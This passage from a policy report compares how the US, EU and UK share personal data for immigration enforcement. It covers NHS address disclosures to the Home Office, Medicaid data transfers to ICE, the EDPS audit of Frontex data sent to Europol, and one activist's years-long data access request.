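The withdrawal seems to have worked. The Home Office can still ask for an address to protect someone's welfare, but NHS England's *National Back Office for the Personal Demographics Service* states that it had released nothing on those grounds between May 2018 and November 30, 2023. Its activity tables for January, February, March and May 2026 also list no Home Office requests.

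However, the government withdrew an agreement without repealing the power behind it. The issue has returned because the NHS now uses a data platform supplied by Palantir. In Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026), a health minister states that the NHS keeps full control of the data and that the supplier may not use or share it for its own purposes. Those limits on the supplier don't determine when the NHS itself may disclose an address.

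### Comparison with the United States

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis for sharing | A statute, or often a routine use that the agency publishes itself | Specific laws for each large database, plus general data protection law | Data protection law combined with broad statutory powers |
| Notice | Federal Register notices, privacy assessments and a public AI inventory | A general duty to inform people, with exceptions; a closed register for migration AI | A general duty to inform people, with an exemption for immigration control |
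| Independent enforcement | Courts can issue orders; auditors mostly recommend | Courts and data regulators can issue orders | Courts and the ICO can issue orders |
| Individual remedy | The Privacy Act covers only citizens and green card holders; others rely mainly on other laws | Access, correction, complaint and compensation, whatever the person's nationality | Similar rights, which the immigration exemption can restrict |

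The EU's specific laws make it harder for an agency to invent a new use for its data, but legislators can still approve one, as they did with Eurodac. The UK's approach is closer to that of the United States. The NHS used a general power to help investigate crime, much as CMS relies on a 1952 provision to share Medicaid data, although the American provision requires agencies to comply.

Stronger regulators haven't always produced faster results. Large transfers from Frontex to Europol began in 2016, but the EDPS audit that ended them came six years later. A US judge blocked the Medicaid transfers within about two months, although CMS later sent ICE data that it should have withheld. The states could sue only because they had learned of the transfers, whereas a regulator can investigate when nobody outside the agencies knows enough to bring a case, as the EDPS did with Frontex.

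Individual rights can also take years to enforce. Natalie Gruber, an Austrian activist who helped document the forced return of migrants at Europe's borders, asked Europol for her data in 2022 and learned that it had a file on her. Europol refused to show it to her, saying disclosure could jeopardize criminal investigations. Gruber complained to the EDPS the same year, and Solomon reported in July 2025 that she was still waiting for a decision.
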